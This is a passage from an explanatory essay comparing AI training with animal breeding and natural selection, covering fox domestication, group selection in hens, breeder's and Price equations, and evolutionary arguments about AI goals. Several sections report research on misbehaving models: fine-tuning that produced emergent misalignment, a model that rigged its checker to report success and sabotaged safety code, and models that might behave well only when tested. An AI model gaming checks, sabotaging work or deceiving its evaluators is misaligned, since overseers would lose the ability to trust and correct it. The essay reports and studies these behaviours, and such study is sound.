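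So far this supports Christiano, but the tame foxes also changed in ways nobody had selected for. White patches appeared in their coats, some tails curled, and their skulls changed shape. The foxes became the main evidence for a "domestication syndrome", the idea that selecting any mammal for tameness also produces a set of other traits seen in dogs and pigs. One proposed explanation involves the neural crest, a group of cells in the embryo that develop into pigment cells, parts of the face and the glands that release stress hormones. If tameness comes from a weaker neural crest, the coat and face would change too.

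Around 2020, Kathryn Lord and colleagues cast doubt on the story. They traced the foxes' ancestors to farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century and already had friendly and spotted ones, so the experiment had not started with wild animals. A rare colour can also become common by chance when each generation has so few parents. Lord's team also found little evidence that other domestic species share the full set of traits. Defenders of the experiment reply that some traits did become much more common in the tame line. About 12 per cent of tame foxes had a white star on the forehead, against fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary farm foxes. Floppy ears, which popular accounts often mention, stayed rare in both. People who explain AI can safely use the foxes to show that tameness responds quickly to selection, but they should be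 more careful about claiming that changes in ears and tails came with it.

Hens are a clearer case because the cause of the by-product is easier to see. Breeders had long selected hens by how many eggs each one laid. But in a crowded cage, a hen can do well partly by pecking her neighbours away from the food, and sometimes by pecking them to death, so a breeder who counts each bird's eggs may be selecting aggressive birds. William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, instead housed related hens together and kept or rejected each family according to how the whole group did. Within a few generations, yearly deaths in the cages fell from 68 per cent to about 9 per cent, and the number of eggs per hen placed in a cage more than doubled. A commercial strain bred for individual output did much worse in such cages.

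Selection went wrong for different reasons in the hens and the foxes, if it went wrong in the foxes at all. The number of eggs per hen was a bad measure because aggression was one way to score well on it. Curly tails did nothing for a fox's score, and presumably appeared through some biological link to the trait being selected, or by chance. A developer who sees only that a model has an unwanted habit has to find out which kind of problem it is, because the remedies differ. Muir fixed the problem with the hens by changing what he counted. The version of ChatGPT that flattered its users had a problem similar to the hens'. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to flattery.

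### When bad code makes a bad character

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a by-product that looks more like the foxes' tails. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000. In each example, a user asked for help with a program, and the reply contained an undisclosed security hole. None of the examples concerned politics, violence or AI.

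The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming. On a small set chosen to show the effect, about a fifth of its answers were alarming. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave a bored user dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers. The rate was much lower on a wider set of questions, and the effect was weaker in other models the team tried. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment. "Misalignment" is the usual term for an AI system acting against what its developers or users want. Beforehand, the team had given a list of possible results to AI researchers to judge, and those researchers found this one surprising.

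Other groups soon produced the same effect by training models far smaller than GPT-4o on bad medical advice or reckless financial tips. OpenAI researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for what had changed inside the model. They found a feature that was most active on text by morally dubious characters, and turning it up or down made the bad behaviour stronger or weaker. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely removed the bad behaviour.

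In November 2025, Anthropic described a case that involved both kinds of by-product. Its researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making the program that checked its work always report success. As with the hens, the measure rewarded the wrong thing. But the model also began to behave badly in ways that earned it no reward, such as sometimes sabotaging code for safety research when asked to help with it.

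In both breeding and training, changing one trait also changes others, apparently because they depend on the same parts. In foxes, those parts would be genes that affect several traits. In a language model, they seem to be features used in many kinds of answer. This similarity is real but so general that it extends well beyond breeding. For example, a mechanic who stiffens a car's suspension to improve the cornering also changes how the car rides over bumps.

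One of Betley's control experiments counts against any closer match. The researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That copy did not turn nasty. Anthropic got a similar result when it told a model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Breeding has no equivalent, because a fox's tail can't depend on the reason the breeder gives for choosing its parents. Betley's model was trained on text, and what it learned from the code depended on what the surrounding words implied about the character who would write it.

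The resemblance is therefore mainly in the outcome. A listener who knows about the foxes might well predict that training a model for one thing could change others, but could not predict which ones, or that a different sentence in the request would prevent the change, or that a few hundred examples would undo it.

### What a breeder cannot do

Breeders can choose only among the animals they have. They can't breed a dog that speaks English, because no puppy speaks it slightly better than its littermates. Gradient descent doesn't need a suitable variant to appear first, so it can move a model towards abilities that no earlier version had to any useful degree.

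Selection is also slow. Foxes breed once a year, so Trut needed about a decade to get ten generations. Betley's team could change a model's character in far less time than a fox takes to grow up. People who think of AI training as breeding will probably expect unwanted changes to appear gradually over years, leaving plenty of time to notice them.

Breeding also changes animals' brains only indirectly. Choosing parents changes the mix of genes in the next generation, the genes influence how brains develop, and each animal then learns from its own life. AI training adjusts a model's weights directly, so in this respect the everyday word "training" is a better description than "breeding". Scientific American's *How Understanding Animals Can Help Us Maximize Artificial Intelligence*, an older essay by a former animal trainer, compares rewarding an AI system to teaching a dog to sit with praise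 and treats. Such lessons change one dog, and its puppies have to learn them from scratch. AI training also changes one model, but the developer can then make any number of copies of it.

The essay also describes a fault that trainers look out for. If an oven buzzer goes off each time the owner says "sit", the dog may come to treat the buzzer as part of the command. A model can pick up accidental signals in the same way, and a developer who knows this can search the training data for them. The breeding analogy doesn't give developers similar guidance on what to look for.

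Heritability has no proper counterpart in AI training. A copy of a model has all of the original's weights, so nothing is lost between parent and offspring. The closest parallel is when a developer trains several versions and releases the one with the best test results, which is one of the few points where developers choose among variants. Part of that version's score is usually luck, so it will probably do a little worse on a new test, much as the offspring of prize cows fall short of their parents.

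Turing noticed a related limit in teaching by reward and punishment alone. The amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would take many blows before finding the whole text. Breeding has a similar limit, since a breeder's decision about an animal conveys only whether it should have offspring, and how many. By contrast, every token of text in pretraining provides information about how to adjust the weights.

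Supporters of the analogy find these differences reassuring. They argue that if a blunt tool like breeding gave people Labradors, a much more precise one should do better. But a more precise and faster tool also lets developers make mistakes that no breeder could, such as turning a well-behaved model into a harmful one in an afternoon. Supporters add that a dog's genome can't encode an idea as complicated as what people want from a companion, while a language model can describe fairly well what its developers want from it. That is true, but a model that can describe good behaviour won't necessarily behave well.

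### Whether the analogy is too comforting

Some critics think the breeding analogy gives a false sense of security even with these corrections. They point to the tiger, which is bright orange because deer and other prey can't easily tell orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for their prey to see but left them conspicuous to anyone with human colour vision. The critics argue that training will likewise shape a model in the respects that developers test and may leave it strange in the respects they don't. They also cite the pug, which was bred for a flat face and struggles to breathe as a result, even though its breeders could see and handle the animal throughout. Those breeders were also only varying a dog, a familiar animal with known limits, whereas AI developers have no such starting point.

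The tiger argument goes too far in suggesting that a model could turn out any way at all wherever nobody is checking. Gradient descent tends to find simple patterns that fit the training data, and developers can add millions of examples wherever they see a gap. A more accurate worry is that developers often don't know which behaviour a given set of examples will teach. In emergent misalignment, for example, the model's bad answers had a common character, which researchers could find and reverse, but the people who assembled the insecure code had no way to predict it from the examples.

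Christiano's own post contains a harder objection to his analogy. He agrees with Yudkowsky that sufficiently capable AI systems with very different motives would all behave well in training to keep their influence over the world. Breeders don't face this problem. A fox doesn't know that its reaction to being stroked will decide whether it has pups, so the reaction shows its temperament. Language models, however, are trained on a great deal of text about how developers train and test them. If a model could recognise a test and had a reason to pass it, its good behaviour in the test would be weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere, and selecting the best-behaved version would not help. Christiano thinks researchers can study this kind of deception before it becomes dangerous, but Yudkowsky has argued that many of the worst problems will not appear until it is too late.

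## Natural selection and gradient descent compared step by step

Unlike the breeding analogy, the evolution analogy has no person in charge of selection. The idea is that a blind procedure, repeated often enough, can produce something that works very well and that nobody designed. Natural selection and gradient descent both fit that description, and scientists describe them with nearly the same equation. But most of what people commonly say about evolution is wrong when applied to training.

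Natural selection works on a population. Offspring inherit copies of their parents' genes, with a few copying errors and, in sexual species, a reshuffling of the two parents' genes. Heritable traits that helped the parents leave offspring then become a little more common. Gradient descent involves no reproduction or death, because the program adjusts and overwrites a single set of weights at each step.

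### The slope that both procedures follow

In the 1970s the biologist Russell Lande published an equation for how selection changes several traits at once:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here z̄ lists a population's average traits, such as height and weight, and Δz̄ is the change in those averages over one generation. The selection gradient β contains one number for each trait. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, a review of the theory, defines it as the slope of the logarithm of mean fitness. It measures how quickly the population's average success in leaving offspring would grow if the average trait rose slightly. G is a table showing how much heritable variation each trait has and how strongly traits tend to be inherited together. Breeders use the same equation for several traits at once, with a different letter for Δz̄.

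Gradient descent, with all the weights gathered into one list θ, is

Δθ = −η∇L

where ∇L is the list of slopes of the loss and η is the learning rate. The minus sign is there because training lowers the loss, while selection raises fitness. In both equations the change is a slope multiplied by something that scales it. The philosopher Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent".

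A model with only two weights, a and b, is enough to show the arithmetic. Let its loss be

L = (a − 3)² + (b + 1)²

so that the best values are a = 3 and b = −1. If both weights start at 0, the loss is 9 + 1 = 10. The slope for a is 2(a − 3) = −6, and the slope for b is 2(b + 1) = 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, a rises by 0.6 and b falls by 0.2. The loss at (0.6, −0.2) is 5.76 + 0.64 = 6.4. The second step uses the slopes at the new point and brings the loss to about 4.1, and after ten steps it is about 0.12.

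Now let a and b be a population's averages for two traits, and let the logarithm of its mean fitness be −L. The selection gradient at (0, 0) is (6, −2). If each trait has a heritable variance of 0.1 and the two vary independently, the next generation's averages are (0.6, −0.2), the same point gradient descent reached. But if the population has no heritable variation in b, the averages move to (0.6, 0), no matter how strongly selection favours a lower b.

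If the two traits tend to be inherited together, b can rise even though selection favours a lower b. With a genetic covariance of 0.05, a changes by 0.1 × 6 + 0.05 × (−2) = 0.5, and b changes by 0.05 × 6 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.1. Selection on b itself contributes −0.2 to the change in b, and selection on a contributes +0.3. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* uses this division into direct and indirect effects in experiments on a plant of the cabbage family. According to *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*, wild populations often fail to evolve as biologists predict, or evolve the opposite way, because the trait of interest is correlated with others that nobody measured.

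Plain gradient descent has no such filter, since it uses the same learning rate for every weight.

Both procedures can fail by taking steps that are too long. AI developers know this as the problem of a learning rate set too high. Ridenhour (2026), in *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation*, proves that a population near a fitness peak will settle there if its genetic variance multiplied by the curvature of the peak is below 2. Above that limit, it can overshoot, land further away than it started, and overshoot again. The same rule holds for the two weights. The curvature of L is 2 in each direction, so the learning rate has to be below 1. At exactly 1, the weights jump back and forth forever between (0, 0) and (6, −2), and the loss stays at 10. At 1.1, the first step raises the loss to 14.4.

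Lande's equation is an idealisation that assumes a very large, sexually reproducing population and traits that depend on a great many genes with tiny effects. It also describes averages rather than individual animals, whereas the gradient descent equation is an instruction that a computer carries out on a particular model.

### When random mutation amounts to gradient descent

Lande's equation leaves out where variation comes from. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2021) starts the comparison with random changes and no slopes. In the procedure it analyses, a program adds a small random number to every weight of a neural network and computes the loss again. The program keeps the change if the loss has not risen and otherwise restores the old weights. It then tries another random change.

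The researchers proved that as the mutations get smaller, the average path of the weights approaches the path of gradient descent. About half of all small random changes lower the loss, and the program throws away the other half. Over many trials, the sideways parts of the remaining changes cancel out, so the average change points straight down the slope. Any single run wanders around this average path, so the researchers describe the procedure as gradient descent with noise.

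The exact equation for the average step depends on how strict the selection is. If the program never accepts a change for the worse, the length of the average step barely depends on how steep the slope is. If it sometimes accepts a slightly worse network, the average step follows the ordinary gradient descent equation, with a learning rate determined by the size of the mutations and the strictness of the selection.

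To test the result, they trained a network with 7,489 weights to reproduce a sine curve. Averaged over 100 runs, mutation and selection gave nearly the same weights as gradient descent, though the weights from individual runs varied around those values. With larger mutations, the weights no longer matched. In theory, a network can still learn from somewhat larger mutations, though in a different way, but very large ones are useless.

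This is a real mathematical link, but a narrower one than "training is evolution" suggests. A company training a model gets one run, not the average of a hundred. The procedure also lacks most of what people mean by evolution. It has a single network with no offspring or rivals, and Whitelam and colleagues point out that it doesn't need a population. The bacterium *E. coli* finds food in a similar way, tumbling in a random direction and then swimming for longer if conditions are improving, but nobody would say it is evolving towards the food. Grimmer objects that the rule for accepting mutations comes from statistical physics and has no basis in population genetics, and that biologists therefore learn nothing about evolution from the result.

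The equivalence also leaves out efficiency. A random step makes much less progress than a step of the same length down the slope, and the gap widens as the number of weights grows. In a model with a million weights, a random step of length 1 is spread across a million perpendicular directions, one of which can be taken as the gradient. By Pythagoras' theorem, the step typically moves a distance of about 1/√1,000,000, or one thousandth, along any one of them, so nearly all of it is perpendicular to the gradient.

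The formula from the 2021 paper can be used to estimate how many random mutations it would take to match one step of gradient descent. If σ is the typical change to one weight, a mutation of a million weights has a length of about 1,000σ, but the average progress down the slope, counting rejected mutations as zero, is only about 0.4σ. Matching a gradient step of the same length would therefore take about 2,500 trials, or about 1.6 million for a model with 405 billion weights. These figures are underestimates, because a mutation that long would usually raise the loss through its movement across the slope. Gradient descent computes all the slopes at once, which takes only a few times as much work as computing the loss once.

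These figures are for trying one random change at a time. Evolutionary methods that pool the results of many variants can do better, and Whitelam and colleagues mention some that compete with gradient-based methods on hard reinforcement-learning problems. But a developer who can compute the slopes of the loss from a formula has little reason to guess which direction is downhill.

### One law, or a way of sorting

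The evolutionary biologist Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, makes the broadest claim about the likeness. He starts from an equation that George Price published in 1970 for the change in a population's average trait:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

The first term is the covariance between the trait θ and relative fitness w, and the second is the average difference between offspring and their parents, weighted by fitness. Suppose half of a population has a trait value of 1 and a relative fitness of 0.8, while the other half has a trait value of 3 and a relative fitness of 1.2. The average trait value is 2 and the covariance is 0.2, so if the offspring match their parents, the next generation's average is 2.2. If every offspring falls 0.05 short of its parent, the next average is 2.15.

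The first term is also equal to the variance of the trait (1 in this example) multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait (0.2). Frank generalises this to

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of performance. The metric M stretches or shrinks the step in each direction, as G does in Lande's equation. The bias b covers changes that don't come from the current slope, such as momentum, which carries earlier movement into the next step. The last term, ξ, is noise. If the population's spread shrinks towards a single point, the slope across the population becomes an ordinary gradient, and the equation describes one set of weights.

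With suitable choices of M, b and ξ, Frank's equation covers plain gradient descent and Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss. It also covers Adam, a popular version of gradient descent that takes a weight's recent slopes into account, and stochastic gradient descent, in which each step uses a different sample of the data, as in language-model training. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) works out the parallel with Newton's method. Selection reduces a population's variation most in the directions where fitness curves most sharply, so over a moderate time it behaves much like a cautious form of Newton's method.

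The fact that training fits the equation is not evidence that training is a kind of evolution, or that a model will turn out like an evolved animal. Frank writes that the law is not an empirical hypothesis, and that it begins as a way of dividing any change into parts. It applies equally to a statistician who revises a probability in light of new data. Frank also notes a difference that matters for the analogy, which is that natural processes determine the metric in biology, whereas people choose it in machine learning.

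Grimmer thinks Frank's law classifies procedures but doesn't identify which of them could be evolution. He particularly objects to the noise, which Frank adds to complete the equation without deriving it from biology. Grimmer's own derivation begins with an old disagreement between the statistician Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright, who had worked on cattle breeding for the US government. Fisher thought that large populations climb predictably towards higher fitness, while Wright thought that small groups drift at random and sometimes cross a valley of lower fitness to a higher peak.

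Grimmer proves that both descriptions can be true of the same population of asexual organisms. One can divide Fisher's large population into small groups that drift as Wright imagined, provided that the drift exactly matches the variation that mutation adds, minus any growth in the variation within the group. Stochastic gradient descent with added noise of this kind faithfully simulates asexual evolution. The Adam optimizer does not, unless its momentum term is changed.

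This proof is the strongest formal link so far between natural selection and gradient descent, and it comes with a procedure for checking the link. Developers don't follow that procedure when they train chatbots, because they have no reason to add noise of the size that genetic drift requires. The proof also doesn't cover sexually reproducing species such as humans, whose evolution is the one usually compared to AI training.

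### What varies and what decides

Training involves chance. The starting weights are random, the program usually draws the text for each batch at random, and in reinforcement learning the model samples its answers. All of these can affect which weights a run ends with, but the program doesn't make random changes to the weights and then keep or reject them.

The two procedures also differ in how they assign credit. An animal survives or dies as a whole, so a useful mutation can disappear because its carrier had bad luck or an unrelated defect, and a harmful one can spread alongside a useful neighbour. Sexual reproduction helps separate neighbouring genes over generations. Gradient descent computes a separate correction for each weight, based on how that weight contributed to the error. Each correction is only a local estimate, calculated as if that weight moved slightly and the others stayed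 fixed. All the weights actually move together, which is another reason to keep the steps small.

Natural selection and gradient descent also differ in what determines the outcome. Fitness summarizes which organisms left offspring in a particular place and time, and it changes when the climate changes or predators get faster. Gradient descent instead uses a loss, a formula that people write before the run. The formula stays the same throughout pretraining, and when it changes for post-training, it is because developers decided to change it.

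Neither procedure has foresight. Selection can't keep a useless organ just because it would be useful in a million years, and gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. Perhaps the most helpful thing people can learn from the evolution analogy is that a long series of small local improvements, made without foresight, can produce something as complicated as an eye or a language model.

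### How much one generation can learn

A choice supplies information, which mathematicians measure in bits. Choosing between two equally likely options supplies one bit, and choosing among eight supplies three, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

Yudkowsky used this to argue that evolution is slow. In his post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, two parents have 16 children, of whom on average only two, or one in eight, live to reproduce, so selection supplies at most three bits. A later summary, *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, traces the idea to a 1995 paper by Robert Worden and adds that it seems to conflict with a computer simulation.

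Worden's limit applies to the whole species. If each pair has N offspring, the species gains at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run, which is again three bits for 16 offspring. He counts information in visible traits. If half the members of a species have blue eyes and half have brown, the species gains one bit when all of them have blue. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) puts the limit for the design of the brain below one bit per generation. At 25 years per generation, the human brain would have gained less than 80,000 bits, or about ten kilobytes, in two million years.

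The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, sexual reproduction allows a population to gain on the order of √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome in bits. Worden estimates that this would mean up to 10,000 bits per generation for humans. MacKay's result depends on the assumption that the effects of different genes simply add up. Worden, writing after MacKay's death in 2016, calls this assumption absurd because many genes are useful only in combination. If a chain of chemical reactions needs ten enzymes and one doesn't work, the other nine achieve little.

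"Information" has no single meaning here, which is part of the trouble. The geneticist Motoo Kimura counted log₂(1/p) bits when a type that starts as a fraction p of the population takes over completely. By this measure, a type that starts as one in a thousand would add about ten bits, however long it takes to spread. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) criticises Kimura's work.

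In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a more general limit that also allows for chance. This limit rises with the size of the population and how much its members differ in fitness. For a sexual population of 10,000 with a variance in relative fitness of 0.1, it is roughly 1,400 bits per generation. They explain that the earlier limits were so low because they assumed that selection determines the result with certainty, which takes a lot of selection for each bit. Weak selection on many genes at once is much more efficient. In one of their simulations, each of 1,000 genes held less than a tenth of a bit, but together they held 88 bits.

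In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that natural selection could teach our ancestors only "a handful" of bits per generation. This claim often accompanies the evolution analogy. It matches Worden's answer, but the newer proof doesn't support it as a general law. However, a ceiling of 1,400 bits doesn't show that evolution ever learned that fast. A safer claim is that choosing one of eight offspring supplies at most three bits.

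Training still has far more information to work with. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token of text can supply up to about 17 bits, and a batch of two million tokens can supply up to about 33 million bits. The weights absorb much less, since most text is partly predictable and much of the rest is noise. But even a small fraction of 33 million bits is a lot for one step, and a long run has hundreds of thousands of steps.

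Reinforcement learning is much closer to natural selection in how little information its feedback provides, a limit Turing saw in teaching by reward. Marking an answer right or wrong provides at most one bit, even if the answer is thousands of tokens long, so eight attempts at a request yield at most eight bits. Gradient descent then uses those few bits to adjust all the weights.

### A recipe for a brain

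The human genome has about three billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four kinds of base, so recording each one takes two bits, and the genome could hold about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they fill about 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much.

Both figures measure storage space, which is an upper limit on content. Hledík and colleagues think the genome contains far less than six billion bits of information, because much of the sequence is more or less random. Model weights also take up more space than they need. Developers can often round them to four bits each without doing much harm, which would shrink this model to about 200 gigabytes, still vastly more than the genome.

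The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the genome has room for less than a tenth of a bit per neuron. That is too little to list the brain's connections. The genome is closer to a recipe, with instructions for making kinds of cells, for where they should grow and for how their connections should change with experience. The brain then develops and learns for years. Natural selection acts on this recipe only indirectly, through how well the resulting people survive and reproduce. All the information it contributes to the brain has to pass through the genome, which is why people call the genome a bottleneck.

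Training has no such bottleneck. It adjusts the weights themselves, and the finished model uses those same weights to produce text.

A network's weights can be matched with different parts of biology. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) matches the genotype, an organism's genes, with the weights, and the phenotype, its body and behaviour, with the changing states of the network's neurons. This works for the equations but leaves out the years in which a brain grows and learns. Midler and Vazquez (2026) distinguish two ways to bring evolution into models of learning. In the first, evolution sets a network's starting condition and the network then learns for itself. In the second, programmers select among networks and change the winners' weights at random, with no other learning. The first is close to Turing's plan for a child machine, and on that view training corresponds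 to the education of a single brain. The second is like freezing the connections in an animal's brain at birth.

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman argues that gradient descent resembles evolution rather than human learning. He points out that pretraining uses several orders of magnitude more text than any person ever reads. It happens once, before anyone uses the model, just as human evolution came before any child's learning. Further training on one skill can also suddenly ruin another, while human skills fade slowly. He thinks in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, does resemble human learning.

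Buckman is right about the timing and the amount of data, but he also gives the best objection in a footnote. Large models already have more weights than the genome can hold, and at the start of a conversation a model can do far more than a newborn baby. The two sides mostly agree on the facts and disagree about which ones a comparison should preserve. Buckman's version is the better guide to why training takes so much text, but comparing training to one brain's education is more helpful for understanding where a model stores its knowledge of chemistry, because people aren't born knowing chemistry either.

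The bottleneck may also affect what kind of solution each procedure finds. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a small genome favours compact tricks that work in many situations, while gradient descent has room for huge numbers of specific patterns. This is their "wild guess" about why the models of 2024 seemed shallow to them. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with about four operations each, which limits it to about 500 steps in a row for each token. The guess soon became dated, as models that write out long chains of reasoning get around this limit, and by August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares themselves found the newer models less shallow.

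They add that selection can sometimes find deeper tricks than training, because it can change how an organism is built, whereas gradient descent adjusts parameters within an architecture that people have already fixed. They also use the bottleneck to argue that AI systems won't acquire kindness the way humans did, an argument that belongs to the dispute about goals. They are more careful about analogies than many of their readers, and recommend using only specific, narrow ones.

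### Everyday phrases

Some common phrases about evolution are accurate of training, and others are accurate only of one stage or one part of it.

| Everyday statement | Accurate of training? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| "It evolved to do that" | Only loosely | Many small steps changed one set of weights. No population changed. |
| "Survival of the fittest" | Not of a training run | No rival models compete during a run. Developers may train several versions and keep the best. |
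| "Random mutation" | No | The program computes the direction of every change. Chance affects the starting weights, the batches of text and the sampled answers. |
| "Trial and error" | Of reinforcement learning, not of pretraining | The trials are answers to requests, and the same model makes all of them. |
| "Nobody designed it" | Of the weights only | People choose the architecture, the data and the loss. |
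| "It is a blind process" | Of each step | Each step uses only the local slope, but people choose the target. |
| "It inherits what came before" | Yes, when training continues from existing weights | The next stage starts with all of the old weights. A model trained from scratch starts with random ones. |
| "It adapts to its environment" | Partly | The weights come to fit the training data and the scoring rules, which may differ from what users ask for. |
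| "It keeps evolving as we use it" | No | The weights stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. |

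## The argument from human evolution to the goals of AI

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution mainly to argue about what a trained AI will want, and much less to explain how training works. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Hanson (2025) paraphrases the argument of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his paraphrase, people can infer little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from knowing that natural selection or training produced it. According to this argument, nobody could easily have predicted that humans would like ice cream, the sweetener sucralose or sex with contraception, and developers likewise can't predict what an AI will want once it is far more powerful than it was in training.

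The book makes the case largely through stories. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, counted about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens watching Earth, and over 1,400 words about an invented company that trains an AI called Mink. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

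### The premises

Without the stories, the argument has four premises:

1. Natural selection favoured people who passed on more copies of their genes.
2. People nevertheless want other things, and pursue them even when this costs them descendants.
3. Training resembles natural selection in the way that matters here.
4. A powerful AI will have options that it never had in training.

The conclusion is that a powerful AI will pursue something other than what its developers trained it to pursue.

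Biologists call the quantity in the first premise inclusive genetic fitness. It counts the gene copies an individual passes on through its own offspring, plus those it helps pass on by assisting relatives who carry the same genes. The premise is only that selection favored higher fitness over a very large number of generations, longer than most AI developers will ever apply one standard. Evolution doesn't need to have a purpose for this to be true.

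The second premise is about what people want, not only how many children they have. Sweet food used to mean energy, so a taste for sweetness helped our ancestors survive. Sucralose satisfies that taste but supplies almost no energy, and people who know this still put it in their coffee. In an early post, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why people aren't born with a concept of genetic fitness and strategies for achieving it. People born that way would stop eating fatty food once they learned that it no longer improved their fitness, and would never have invented condoms or cookies.

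The third premise is most plausible as a claim about what natural selection and training act on. Natural selection acts on what an animal does, whatever its reasons. The loss likewise depends only on what a model produces. If two different sets of wants would lead to the same behaviour throughout training, the loss will be the same for both.

The fourth premise explains why the difference might appear late. Yudkowsky points out that people kept behaving in ways that spread their genes long after they began to farm. This changed when new technology, including contraception, arrived within a short time. A model might likewise behave well as long as its options are limited.

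None of this implies that the AI will be hostile. Getting from an AI with unintended goals to the death of everyone requires a further step in the book's argument, and evolution is irrelevant to that step.

### Whether selection had a target

In *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, Kaj Sotala rejects the first premise as it is usually worded. He thinks fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not the thing selection favours.

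His example is an imaginary breeder who likes pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a gene variant for pale wings, 48 have one copy and 16 have none. The breeder picks by eye, and lets all 36 of the palest breed, along with 36 of the middling moths and 8 of the dark ones. If each contributes 100 eggs or sperm, 5,400 of these carry the pale variant and 2,600 the dark one. The breeder started with 120 copies of the pale variant and 80 of the dark, so their fitnesses are

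pale: 5,400 / 120 = 45

dark: 2,600 / 80 = 32.5

The breeder was aiming at pale wings, and the two numbers measure how much he favoured them. It would be odd to say that he was aiming at fitness. The calculation is the same if birds do the choosing instead.

In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Dark peppered moths spread in England when soot blackened the cities, and pale ones returned when the air cleared. Some bacteria make a poison and an antidote to it. While these bacteria are rare, the poison kills their rivals. Once all the survivors are immune, making the poison wastes energy, so selection favours bacteria that don't make it. The antidote then becomes useless and disappears too, and bacteria that make the poison can spread again.

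Sotala concludes that selection gave people a mixture of traits, such as caring for their children and feeling jealous, and that people still have them. A developer who trains a model to classify pictures uses the same standard throughout training. Sotala thinks that if evolution suggests anything about that model, it is that the model will keep doing what training selected it to do.

In a reply to the post, the AI researcher Leo Gao granted that "fitness" is a loose name for an objective, but pointed out that wing colours in nature aren't chosen arbitrarily. A breeder picks a colour and then arranges the moths' lives to produce it, whereas wild moths turn dark because dark moths survive in their surroundings. Survival and reproduction are therefore closer to the real target than any colour is. Gao also thinks the argument holds even if the target changes. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program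 for the board game Go, could have learned a tactic that beat weak opponents and dropped it when the opponents learned to defend. Sotala answered that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, whereas selection first favours the bacteria that make poison and then favours those that don't.

Gao's reply is enough to save the premise, because the argument works without the word "target". Sotala's picture classifier is also a poor analogy for a chatbot. In post-training, developers reward a model for pleasing users, writing correct code and refusing dangerous requests, and they change the mixture of rewards from one version to the next. This is closer to the shifting mixture Sotala describes in evolution than to one constant standard.

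*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, where much of this debate takes place, objects that evolution has no goals. This is true, but gradient descent has none either. The post's better point is that an animal's fitness depends on having descendants who inherit its traits. An animal could easily fill its cells with spare copies of its DNA, but this would not make it fitter. If this is right, parents who want children and grandchildren who take after them want something quite close to what selection favoured.

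### Whether people missed the target

There are now more than eight billion people, so by a simple count human genes have done very well. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that most people want many people like themselves to exist in the future, and that their other interests may even have helped increase their numbers. People who spent all their energy on having babies might never have had an industrial revolution, or the population growth that came with it. The author admits that this last argument is speculative.

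Sotala denies that contraception marked a break with the past. People have always had ways to limit their families, including killing newborn children or letting them die. He quotes *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, did this to about one child in five. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, researchers recorded 54 such deaths in 141 births. Foragers want fewer children than farmers do because they have to carry small children from camp to camp and feed them well into their teens, while farmers can put children to work.

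On this account, people have always weighed having children against other things. In a 2022 survey that Sotala cites, 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted any, so a large majority either had children or wanted them. Natural selection gave people a wish for children as well as a wish for sex, and contraception lets them have sex without conceiving but does not remove the wish for children.

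Gao accepts nearly all of this but still defends the premise. In his view, people have kept their old drives, but those drives lead to fewer children in modern conditions. He thinks even foragers probably had enough children to replace themselves, which people in many rich countries no longer do. People could also reproduce very successfully without having that as a goal. A man whose goal was to spread his genes would donate to every sperm bank that would take him, and very few men do.

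The second premise is therefore true as a claim about what people want. But what people want is closer to what selection favoured than the story about contraception suggests. Most people care about having descendants, but they weigh this against many other things they care about. An AI that cared about human welfare in the same way would sometimes sacrifice people to its other interests. Nobody should want to put such a system in charge of anything important, but it would be very different from the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which cares nothing for people.

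Humans are also still evolving. Birth rates have been low for only a few generations, and people who want large families leave more descendants than people who don't. If that desire is partly heritable, selection may yet narrow the gap between people's goals and reproductive success.

### Whether training is more like growing up

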